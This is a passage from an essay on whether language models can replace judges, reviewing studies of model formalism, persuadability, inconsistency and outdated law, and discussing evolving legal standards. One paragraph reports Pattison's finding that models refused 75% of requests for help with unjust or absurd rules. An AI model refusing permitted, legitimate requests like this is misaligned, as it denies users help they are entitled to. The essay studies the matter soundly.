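The judges who spared Horvat were probably not applying equity. His regret and his work for reconciliation came after the crimes. They might justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal was about guilt, and no lawgiver would have wanted to exempt a man because he was sorry later. The judges' leniency looks more like mercy or bias. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so it is unclear whether Horvat's character caused the leniency. A judge who followed Aristotle would have ignored his character, as GPT-4o did.

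None of the three groups (judges, students and GPT-4o) mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its decisions and never discussed policy, whereas 63% of the students did. Unlike GPT-4o, three of the 31 judges, who had an hour for the task, wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they gave.

Posner and Saran nevertheless conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. They argue that it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. But the students might have been better at reading and applying a precedent and still be worse at most of a judge's work. To support their conclusion, Posner and Saran need some reason to think that the judges' departures from precedent were wise, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

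### Instructing the model to weigh more than the law

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. GPT-4o now mentioned Horvat's later good works in its reasons, but only to dismiss them, and his character still had no detectable effect on the result. Oddly, the precedent also stopped having an effect. Two reworded versions of the instruction, one of which asked about remorse, gave similar results.

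Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five imaginary judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate one of their party. They asked it how each of the five would decide Horvat's appeal when the precedent favoured conviction. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would abstain, so it could describe judges who put morality or consequences ahead of precedent. But when they told it to adopt various judicial philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it argued that requiring specific direction would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance.

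Posner and Saran think this answer suggests that the model treats a realist as someone who applies the law while explaining why it is good. The answer may also have been sensible, because a judge who cared only about justice might well want to convict a man who knowingly supplied killers, and would then agree with a judge who followed the precedent. The instruction about sympathy has a similar weakness, because it tested whether GPT-4o would copy a habit of human judges that a judge could properly refuse to copy. None of the prompts gave the model a power like the Chancellor's to stop someone from using the law unjustly.

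Posner and Saran also asked the model to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely than before, but the defendant's character now affected its answers. They report that it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did, yet they describe the change as a step towards the judges' behaviour.

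They also reran the original experiment 14 times, twice with GPT-4o at other settings and otherwise with later models, some of which could read the whole file. In 12 of the reruns, the decisions were closer on average to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. Making the defendant sympathetic had no consistent effect. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, was harder on him.

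Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the group, was a much stricter formalist than GPT-4o. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply that it upheld nearly every conviction when the precedent favoured doing so and overturned nearly every one when the precedent didn't.

### A cap on damages

Because few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska would allow her the full sum, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

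Which state's law applies depends on where the case is heard. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states while the friends lived in the other, so the two doctrines gave opposite results. The researchers also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Together, these variations produced eight versions of the case.

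Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5. In all 200 runs, the model gave the answer that the study counted as correct, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no detectable effect on the model or the judges.

| Court | Accident | Friends' home | Correct result by design | Judges who reached it | GPT-5 runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
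| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

As the experiment defined it, the law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to take two-thirds of the award from a badly injured woman. Many judges dislike such caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. GPT-5 accepted the cap as the case materials described it and applied it in exactly the cases where the design required it.

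GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tried first, followed the law in 90% of its decisions. In all 21 departures, the South Dakota standard pointed to Kansas law, but the model applied Nebraska law and awarded Parker the full sum. Seven of those opinions mentioned the cap, and one described Nebraska's law as fitting the idea of compensating the victim.

### Errors, equity or permitted judgement

How to interpret the gap between 100% and 52% depends on why the judges departed from the expected answer. Many of them made a mistake. South Dakota courts consider where the parties lived at the time of the accident, but Rodgers moved away afterwards, and some judges went by his new address. Nine of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap made this mistake, as did five of the nine who wrongly imposed it. GPT-4o made it in 12 of its 21 departures. The judges also had only 50 minutes and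 worked without the clerks and colleagues who normally help them.

A wish to do justice explains less of the pattern than one might infer from the totals. Nineteen judges avoided a cap that the law required, but ten imposed one that it did not require, cutting Parker's award by $500,000. The judges applied the cap in 32% of the cases where the law required it and in 30% of the cases where it did not. A dislike of caps might explain why more departures favoured Parker than not, but it does not explain the ten that reduced the award. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, the sample is too small to establish that the judges disliked caps.

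Two judges in Wyoming showed the clearest sign of equity. The accident had happened in Kansas, so the rule required the cap, but both judges avoided it by openly invoking an exception for results that offend public policy. None of the 17 judges who avoided the cap in South Dakota mentioned that exception. They may have had it in mind, since a standard lets a judge reach the result she prefers without admitting to an exception, but we can't tell from their opinions whether they did.

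Even a judge who avoided the cap for the sake of justice might not have been doing equity in Aristotle's sense. A cap of this size affects only people with serious injuries, so the Kansas legislature must have foreseen someone like Parker. A judge who asks what the lawgiver would have said therefore has to apply the cap, though one who looks to justice and the common good, as Aquinas advised, might refuse. GPT-5's readiness to apply the cap doesn't show how it would treat the man with the iron ring, because the lawgiver never thought of a case like his.

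Many of the judges may also not have departed from the law. South Dakota's standard requires courts to consider where the injury and the careless conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. Under the accompanying guidance, a shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and Parker's treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran are not sure that such an answer is wrong. If it is permissible, the law required a single answer only from the 13 Wyoming judges, ten of whom gave it.

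GPT-5's perfect score under the standard would then mean much less. Klerman and Spamann built the case so that the standard would have one right answer, and the file included two South Dakota decisions that had applied the law of the parties' shared home. Finding and following those decisions is competent legal work, but it is closer to applying a rule than to deciding what is reasonable when no court has settled the point. If the standard was open, GPT-5 chose the same side all 100 times on a question that divides judges.

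The experiment also can't separate the effect of a law being a rule or a standard from the effect of which place's law it favours. Wyoming's law is a rule and favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's is a standard and is treated in the experiment as favouring the parties' home. The judges followed the law in ten of 13 cases in Wyoming and 22 of 48 in South Dakota. Rules may constrain judges more than standards do, or the judges may just have found it natural to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. They did so in 36 of the 61 cases, although it was the correct choice under the experiment's design in only 13.

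GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never. This doesn't show that it follows standards more readily than rules, because a model that always chose the law of the friends' home state would get the same score. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to test a rule that favours the home state's law and a standard that favours the law of the place of the accident.

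Posner and Saran tried several other models on the accident case. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. Like GPT-4o, both Llama models tended to avoid the cap.

Posner and Saran conclude that models are becoming stricter formalists as they improve, and they think this could endanger the rule of law if good judging sometimes requires departing from the rules. They suggest that models become formalist because they learn about judging from textbooks and published opinions, in which judges rarely admit to doing anything except applying the law. Developers' safety training may also make models more formalist. Neither experiment tests these explanations. Posner and Saran also did not ask GPT-5 to consider whether its result was just. In one variation they told it that it was in an experiment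 and that they had chosen the facts deliberately, and it still followed the law every time.

### The wording of a rule and its purpose

The man with the iron ring breaks the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested how models respond to such cases in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, and have since added newer models. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs so that pets won't disturb the customers. A man with an unruly dog violates both the wording of the rule and its purpose, a blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, and a man with a naughty monkey violates only the purpose. Participants rate how far they agree that each person broke the rule.

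Nunes and colleagues compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Some participants read stories from an earlier study, which the models might have memorised, and others read new ones that were not online when the models' training ended. On the new stories, a breach of a rule's wording raised people's ratings by about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale and the models' ratings by 2.6 to 3.5 points. A breach of the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points, so the models weren't relying on the wording alone.

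The researchers then tested four later and cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because courts and agencies are more likely to use cheap models on a large scale. For these models, the wording counted roughly twice as much as the purpose. Their average ratings still correlated with people's, typically at 0.91, whether or not the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale.

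Models differed more when they had to answer yes or no. When a person had broken only the wording of a rule, as a blind man with a guide dog would under a ban on dogs, Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule had been broken in 89% of cases if the prompt mentioned a four-second limit and 98% if it called for 15 seconds of reflection. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 54% and 70%. People also rely more on the wording when they have to wait before answering, but the models had the same time to compute in both versions.

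Nunes and colleagues also made more recent models reason for longer before answering. This had no detectable effect on most of them, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose.

These results show that models can recognise when a rule's wording and purpose conflict. A program would need to do that to correct a rule as Aristotle's judge does. But participants had to say whether the person broke the rule, and someone can answer yes and still think that the restaurant should admit the guide dog. Aristotle's judge likewise accepts that the man with the ring broke the written law, but does not think he should be punished. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the defendant has broken the rule and ask whether to penalise him.

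A model may also identify a good reason for an exception without acting on it. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model set-ups for help getting round rules that didn't deserve obedience, because they were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75% of the requests, although in 57.5% of cases they discussed what was wrong with insisting on the rule. The comparison with judging is loose, because a judge who grants an exception uses a power the law gives her, while these users wanted to evade a rule by themselves. A model could reasonably refuse them and still grant relief as a judge.

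### The skill of the advocate

In court, someone usually has to argue for an exception, and the result may depend on how well they argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested this with 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote short arguments for each side. Another 20 model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that considered only the merits of the case would find for each advocate about half the time.

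Every judge model favoured the stronger advocates. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. When the judges were large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the figure was mostly in the lower half of that range, at 66% to 79%.

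Some influence of this kind is desirable, because a hearing is pointless if no argument can move the judge. Suttle and Lillis found signs that legal content mattered, since an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better than the same advocate without them. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the judge models, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments rated it lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so they don't provide a firm standard. Suttle and Lillis also didn't test human judges, who may be just as susceptible to a good advocate.

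If a model is swayed by how skillfully a case is argued, and not only by its merits, people who ask for exceptions may suffer most. Smith's debtor, for example, has to persuade the judge that a promise not to sue should count even though he neglected the formalities. His claim is equally good whether he argues it well or badly.

Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But advocates may have turned to purpose when the wording was against them, and lost because their cases were weak rather than because models are formalists. Suttle and Lillis give the same warning.

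The order of the arguments should not affect the decision. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. A small model, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 16% to 18% of trials, well above its usual variation between runs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from the law in only 11% of trials, and randomness alone could explain those departures. When it saw no arguments, it gave its most common answer to each case about 90% of the time. At that rate, two runs on the same case would disagree between 8% and 20% of the time.

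Such inconsistency adds to the noise that automation is supposed to remove. In 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers to the same legal dispute, even with the randomness setting at zero. According to Posner and Saran, the worst of these models did so on up to half of the questions. All three models are now old. When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes appeal experiment on GPT-4o with settings that should have reproduced every decision, 24 of the 100 came out differently. GPT-5 never varied in the accident case, but that case was meant to have one right answer, whereas Suttle and Lillis chose disputes on which experienced judges had disagreed.

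## Can a program keep up when values change?

A consistent program would still go wrong if it kept deciding cases the same way after people's values had changed. Legislatures change the law by amending statutes, but courts also change it without changing the words, because standards such as reasonable care depend partly on what the community thinks. Courts in the United States changed the law on punishment this way, and courts in Britain changed the law on medical advice.

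### Cruel and unusual punishment

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court heard the case of a soldier who had lost his citizenship for deserting during the Second World War. Four justices said that what the Amendment forbids depends on a maturing society's "evolving standards of decency", and the Court later adopted this test. The New York Review of Books points out that the Court had already accepted in 1910 that the clause could acquire a wider meaning as public opinion became more humane.

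The justices identify the standards by looking for a national consensus. They mainly count state laws, but also consider how often juries impose the punishment, according to Justia's *Limitations on Capital Punishment*. In 1989, when only two death-penalty states exempted people with intellectual disabilities from execution, the Court allowed states to execute them. By 2002, 18 of the 38 death-penalty states exempted them, and the Court forbade such executions in *Atkins v. Virginia*. Those 18 states were still a minority, but the Court gave more weight to "the consistency of the direction of change".

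Joseph Smith's case spans this change. He was convicted of murder in Alabama in 1998, when the 1989 ruling still applied, and a judge sentenced him to death. After *Atkins*, he argued that his disability ruled out execution. His five IQ scores ranged from 72 to 78, close to Alabama's limit of 70, and the lower federal courts found that he was disabled. In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court left their decision standing in *Hamm v. Smith* but did not settle how courts should weigh several scores.

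Values can also become harsher. In 2008 the Court barred the death penalty for raping a child when the victim survives. ABA Journal's *5-4 Ruling Bars Death Penalty for Child Rape* reported at the time that rape was not a capital crime in 44 states. But Vega (2026) reports in *Judge tests 'evolving standards of decency' doctrine* that at least six states have authorised the penalty in the past three years, and that a federal judge in Missouri has cited these laws as evidence that standards have changed.

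The Court may be moving away from changing standards. In 2019 it relied on the "original and historical understanding" of the Amendment, in a case that the Heritage Foundation treats as a turning point. Vladeck (2026), in *257. Public Executions and the Eighth Amendment*, regrets this shift towards the standards of 1791. The same dispute arises for Aristotle's judge, who asks what the lawgiver would have said if present. Someone has to decide whether that lawgiver holds the values of 1791 or today's, and an automated decision-maker would need that choice written into its program.

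### What a doctor must tell a patient

In 1985 Britain's highest court heard a claim by a patient whose surgeon had not warned her of a small risk to her spinal cord. Most of the judges left the standard largely to the medical profession. The surgeon wasn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have said no more than he did. Lord Scarman agreed that the patient should lose, but thought the standard should depend on what a prudent patient would want to know.

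Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. When a diabetic mother gives birth vaginally, there is a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she thought serious harm was unlikely and that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was left severely disabled. Montgomery lost twice in the Scottish courts, which followed the 1985 decision.

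In 2015 the UK Supreme Court found for her, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. Doctors already owed patients reasonable care, but that duty now required them to disclose more. The judges observed that people no longer saw patients as passive recipients of care, that professional guidance already told doctors to inform them, and that English courts had in practice been moving away from the 1985 decision.

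### Why training looks backwards

A program trained on British decisions up to 2014 would probably have ruled against Montgomery, as both Scottish courts did. Bench-Capon argued in 2020 that machine learning is bound to have this difficulty because it finds a rule that fits past decisions, while a court deciding a hard case makes a rule for future ones. The new rule should be consistent with earlier decisions, but several rules may fit them, just as more than one ranking of values fitted the wild-animal cases. The court may also reinterpret those decisions or respond to a shift in society's values, so it may not adopt the rule that best fits the record.

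He added that past decisions aren't all equally good evidence. Some apply doctrines that courts have since abandoned, and an expert who removes them may leave too few decisions to learn from. Routine decisions are often wrong. Bench-Capon cites a British parliamentary committee that put the error rate for one disability benefit at 50%. He also thought it a mistake to judge a court by the percentage of its answers that are right, because a judge has authority to make the rule, and the rule succeeds if later courts accept it.

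His claims about what machines could do are now out of date. He wrote that prediction programs had been stuck at about 80% accuracy for a long time, that they couldn't anticipate trends in the law, and that he couldn't see them producing arguments about how to balance values. Language models now routinely write such arguments. They have also learned from dissents, law journals and newspapers, so a model with today's abilities and the texts of 2014 could probably have set out Lord Scarman's reasoning, cited the guidance to doctors and predicted that the 1985 decision would be overturned.

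Bench-Capon's distinction between finding a rule and making one still holds despite these advances. Even if the model gave the old decision a 70% chance of being abandoned, that estimate would not determine whether the model should apply the decision to Montgomery or treat it as already abandoned. The Scottish judges applied it, and they may have been right to, because they sat in lower courts.

### How much weight to give recent years

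Suppose 20% of people think doctors should mention a certain risk, and the share rises by three percentage points a year until it reaches 80% after twenty years. A program that weights all twenty years equally will estimate the current share at 50%, the average over the period, instead of 80%.

The delay matters most if the program follows the majority. Opinion passes 50% after ten years, but the average since the beginning doesn't reach 50% until year twenty. For the ten years in between, the program would excuse doctors whom most people would blame. Using only recent records shortens the delay but makes the program more sensitive to passing events. The last column of the table shows the effect of a shocking news story that lowers agreement by 30 points for one year.

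| Records used | Estimate when opinion is at 80% | Delay in noticing the new majority | Effect of a one-year drop of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty years | 50% | 10 years | 1.5 points |
| Last five years | 72.5% | 2.5 years | 6 points |
| Last year | 78.5% | 6 months | 30 points |

A programmer could instead reduce the weight of older records gradually. If a record lost half its weight every five years, the estimate would be about 62%. Recent records may also be scarce. With only ten decisions in the last year, chance alone could easily move the figure by 20 points.

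The program could also fit a line to the trend. This would correctly give 80% in year twenty, but if nobody updated the program, it would predict 110% agreement ten years later. *PILOT* (2024) describes a more flexible version, a program that predicts case outcomes with a correction learned from the date of each case. It can learn how outcomes changed in the past, but not whether the change will continue.

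Nobody can tell from one year's figures whether a fall is temporary or the start of a reversal, and judges have no settled method either. In *Atkins*, the Supreme Court relied on the direction of change, although most death-penalty states still allowed the executions. In the child-rape case, the direction favoured the death penalty, since Louisiana had adopted it for that crime in 1995 and five other states had followed. But the majority relied on how few states had done so. A programmer who wanted to copy the Court would have trouble finding one weighting that produced both results.

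### When a program learns from its own decisions

Giving recent records more weight can't help if the program itself produced them. Suppose 60% of judges would find a certain omission careless, and a program trained on their decisions always gives the majority's answer, as some language models nearly do. Opinion then changes, so that only 30% of judges would find the omission careless. If the program now decides 90% of the cases and judges decide the other 10%, the new records will show a finding of carelessness in 93% of cases. A program retrained on those records will be more confident than before in an answer that most judges would now reject.

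The records will also contain almost no dissent. Lord Scarman's opinion stayed in the law reports for thirty years, where lawyers and judges could return to it. A program could write a dissent on request, but that wouldn't show that anyone held the view. Few people would pay to bring a claim that the program always rejects, so the cases that might reveal a change in values would stop arriving.

Human courts have a milder form of the same problem. Justice Alito, dissenting in the child-rape case, argued that an earlier ruling on the rape of adults had discouraged legislatures from making child rape a capital crime, so the low number of states that had done so partly reflected what legislators thought the Court would allow. The Court's 2008 ruling bars states from executing anyone for the crime, so the absence of executions since then shows nothing about public opinion. The Washington Examiner's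 *Child rape, the death penalty, and a ruling five states want overturned* reports that some of the new state laws are meant to get the 2008 ruling overturned. The legislators know that the Court counts such laws, so the laws are attempts to influence the Court as well as evidence of public opinion.

An operator can weaken the feedback by marking the program's decisions and leaving them out of later training. In the example, the 10% of decisions made by judges would show the true figure of 30%, as long as the judges received a random selection of cases and didn't know what the program would have decided.

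### Tests on outdated and overruled law

Researchers have mostly tested whether programs can handle new statutes and overruled cases, which are easier to score than changed values. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) trained four small language models on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from one period and tested them on others. The models predicted whether a court had granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. Those trained on decisions from 2008–2013 scored 11 to 27 points lower, out of 100, on decisions from 2022–2026 than on decisions from their own period.

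Part of that fall would have happened regardless of the models' age, because wartime decisions were harder to predict even for models trained on them. On those decisions, the old models scored 13 to 18 points lower than the new ones, which is a fairer measure of the effect of age. The models could process only the beginning of long documents, and a much simpler method based on counting words outperformed them within each period. Martial law and new statutes probably explain more of the change than any shift in Ukrainians' values.

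Larger language models can also be out of date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed after the models were trained. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter, but an email is now enough. GPT-5.1 reached the right result on 40% of 115 such questions, and none of its reasoning earned full marks. Letting it search the web raised the share of right results to only 47%, while giving it the version of the law in force on the relevant date raised it to 83%.

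Language models can also make the opposite mistake, applying a new law to a case that the old one governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, after a new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Many of these cases still fell under the old statutes, because courts usually apply the law in force when the events happened. The models had to choose the right provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did.

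On a separate test, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the new code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, so they were familiar with the old law. Reasoning for longer rarely helped. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to nearly 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to roughly 10%. A model that hasn't been exposed to a new law may therefore apply outdated law, but exposure to the new law may also lead a model to apply it to old events.

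Giving the program the law in force on the date of the events works well for statutes, but it would fail for much judge-made law. A common-law court that revises a standard normally applies the new version to the case before it. Montgomery's son was born in 1999, and the Supreme Court judged the obstetrician by the standard it announced in 2015. If a program applied the 1999 standard, a litigant could never benefit from the change she had argued for.

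To follow judge-made law, a program also has to recognise which precedents still stand. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of decisions in which the US Supreme Court had expressly overruled its own precedents. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case in 73% of 236 examples, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. GPT-5's rate was 82% for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882, though there were just 17 of these. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

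The task was easier than a judge's in that the answer was in the text. English courts had drifted away from the 1985 decision on medical advice for years before anyone formally overruled it, and no single document recorded the drift. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for American defence lawyers whose designers left out general case law because they couldn't reliably tell which rulings were still good law. They relied instead on documents that include alerts about overturned cases.

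### Ways to update a program

Retraining helps if it follows chronological order. When Ovcharov trained two of the models on the three periods from oldest to newest, their scores on the newest decisions rose by 16 to 19 points and their scores on the oldest did not fall. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on the newest decisions by 12 to 14 points. But retraining can unintentionally change other answers. A court could guard against this by running each new version on a fixed set of cases and asking a judge to examine every result that differs from the previous version's.

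New statutes don't require retraining, since the operator can give the model the current text, but someone should check that text first. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models had to merge amendments into a statute. They got the text exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Using an official consolidated version avoids this problem. But updating the text doesn't help when a standard changes and its wording stays the same, as happened with "reasonable care" in Montgomery's case.

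For standards, fresh surveys are more promising. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure 80% agreement to within about 2.5 percentage points, and the program's earlier decisions don't directly bias the result. The test in Montgomery's case suits this method well, because a court could ask women with diabetes whether they would want to know about a 9% risk. Surveys suit other questions less well, because respondents haven't heard the evidence or the arguments, and a defendant may need protection from majority opinion. In *Atkins*, Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented partly because the Court's majority had cited opinion polls.

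Human courts could also decide the new questions themselves, which would supply the program with rulings and reasons, including dissents, that it had no part in producing. But a new question can look like an old one. Montgomery's claim was much like the one that failed in 1985, and a program searching for unfamiliar facts might not have referred it to a judge, because the relevant changes had happened outside the case record. Litigants would therefore need a right to ask a human court to reconsider a settled answer, and judges would also need to decide a random share of ordinary cases. Both safeguards would cost money, and a government that had bought the program to save money would be tempted to cut them.

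### Following a change and starting one

All these remedies help a program follow a change that has already begun elsewhere, but courts sometimes start the change themselves. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, the child-rape case, the majority said that it relied on both consensus and "our own independent judgment". A program could easily count state laws, but the justices' own judgement might have led them to forbid a punishment before most states had abandoned it. The case's official summary, or syllabus, presents even a change led by the court as continuity, because the standard remains the same while its application changes with society's values.

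A language model could start a change in a limited sense. If Volokh's program chose the result for which it could write the most persuasive opinion, it might well have chosen Lord Scarman's test in 1985. It is harder to say whether anyone has authorised a program to start such a change. In 1989, the US Supreme Court allowed states to execute people for murders they had committed at 16 or 17. Missouri's highest court held in 2003 that standards had since changed, and set aside Christopher Simmons's death sentence. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in 2005, but Justice Scalia objected in dissent that a lower court had no right to update the Constitution.

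People also disagree about whether judges should have this power at all. In Joseph Smith's case, Alabama asked the Supreme Court to return to the Amendment's original meaning, and 14 state attorneys general urged it to abandon evolving standards, as SCOTUSblog reported. If they had succeeded, citizens who wanted milder punishments would have had to persuade legislators. Supporters of the doctrine reply that prisoners have little influence over legislators.

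An automated court would bring the software supplier into this dispute. Suppose a company replaces its language model with a newer version that applies a stricter disclosure standard to doctors. If the program decides every claim in a state, the law of negligence there changes overnight without a hearing, a vote or a published reason, and the company may not have noticed. A legislature or the state's highest court could prevent this by approving each version and announcing when it takes effect.

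Legislators could also authorise some updates in advance, as governments do when they tie benefits to inflation. A statute might require a survey every two years and require the program to adopt the result unless a court objects. This would suit a question such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. It would work poorly for the Eighth Amendment, because the prisoners protected by the amendment are often unpopular and campaigners would have a strong incentive to influence the survey. Two traders who choose a program for their own disputes can more simply name the version in their contract, though they may regret this if the contract runs for twenty years.

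## Can anyone specify when a value should override a rule?

A legislature that can authorise a program's updates in advance might also try to specify when the program should set a rule aside. Suppose a state adds an exception to its 75-mile limit for drivers taking an injured person to hospital. The program now acquits the woman with the bleeding passenger. It also acquits a getaway driver whose accomplice has been shot, so the legislature excludes emergencies that drivers brought about. The program then convicts a father who accidentally scalded his child and sped to the burns unit.

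Each amendment is itself a rule, so it also covers cases that its drafters never imagined. The legislature could instead tell the program to make an exception whenever the result would be unjust. That instruction leaves no gaps, but the program would then have to determine which results are unjust, which is what the legislature was trying to specify. A useful test would have to be more definite than "do justice" and still catch cases that nobody had listed.

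### Vehicles in the park

The best-known argument about such cases is the 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, in which Hart used the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who he thought had exaggerated the law's uncertainty because they studied too many difficult appeals. Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and that judges have to consider what the law ought to be only in the penumbra.

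Fuller replied with a case that seems to belong in the core. Some patriots want to put a military truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in an apparently clear case, without knowing what the rule is for.

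A test that would have identified the truck as an exception beforehand is hard to find. An exception for vehicles that stay still would also admit a burger van that parks on the grass all day. An exception for monuments would work, but only someone who had already thought of monuments would write it. The rule's purpose helps more if the council wanted safety and quiet, because a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and runs nobody over. But if the council also wanted the park to look like countryside, the truck conflicts with that purpose.

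Tamanaha, in *Another Ride on Vehicles in the Park*, sides with Fuller and argues that purpose affects even the core meaning of the rule. If he is right, a program can't apply the wording first and consider an override afterwards, because its reading of "vehicle" already depends on an assumption about the rule's purpose. This also makes overrides hard to count, since a program that defines "vehicle" as something people drive around the park will admit the memorial truck without recording an override.

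### The heir who poisoned his grandfather

*Riggs v. Palmer*, whose opinions New York Courts publishes, has a similar structure. In 1880 Francis Palmer made a will leaving most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Francis remarried in 1882 and showed some intention of changing the will. Elmer, who knew what he stood to inherit, fatally poisoned him. Elmer was serving his sentence when his aunts sued to stop him from taking the property.

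Judge Earl, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for refusing Elmer the inheritance. He was sure that the legislators, if asked, would have said they did not mean a murderer to inherit from his victim. He argued that the law of wills was meant to carry out people's final wishes. He also relied on common-law maxims, under which nobody may "acquire property by his own crime", and held that these limit every statute. One of his precedents concerned a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. The law was held not to apply to a barber who had opened a vein there, presumably as a treatment.

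Judge Gray answered that the legislature had listed the ways to revoke a will and had ruled out all others. He accepted that Francis would probably have disinherited Elmer if he had known of the plan, but thought this made no difference. He cited a Kentucky case from 1820 in which someone snatched a will and kept it by force, allegedly to stop its maker from destroying it. The court held that the will was valid because the maker had not carried out any of the acts the statute required to revoke it.

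Elmer's case was unusual but foreseeable. The Napoleonic Code already barred people from inheriting from those they had murdered. Earl thought New York's legislators knew of such laws but considered the common-law maxims sufficient. Gray thought the courts had no power to disinherit anyone without such a law. A program that searched the legislative record would also find no such law, and would still need a reason to choose between Earl's inference and Gray's.

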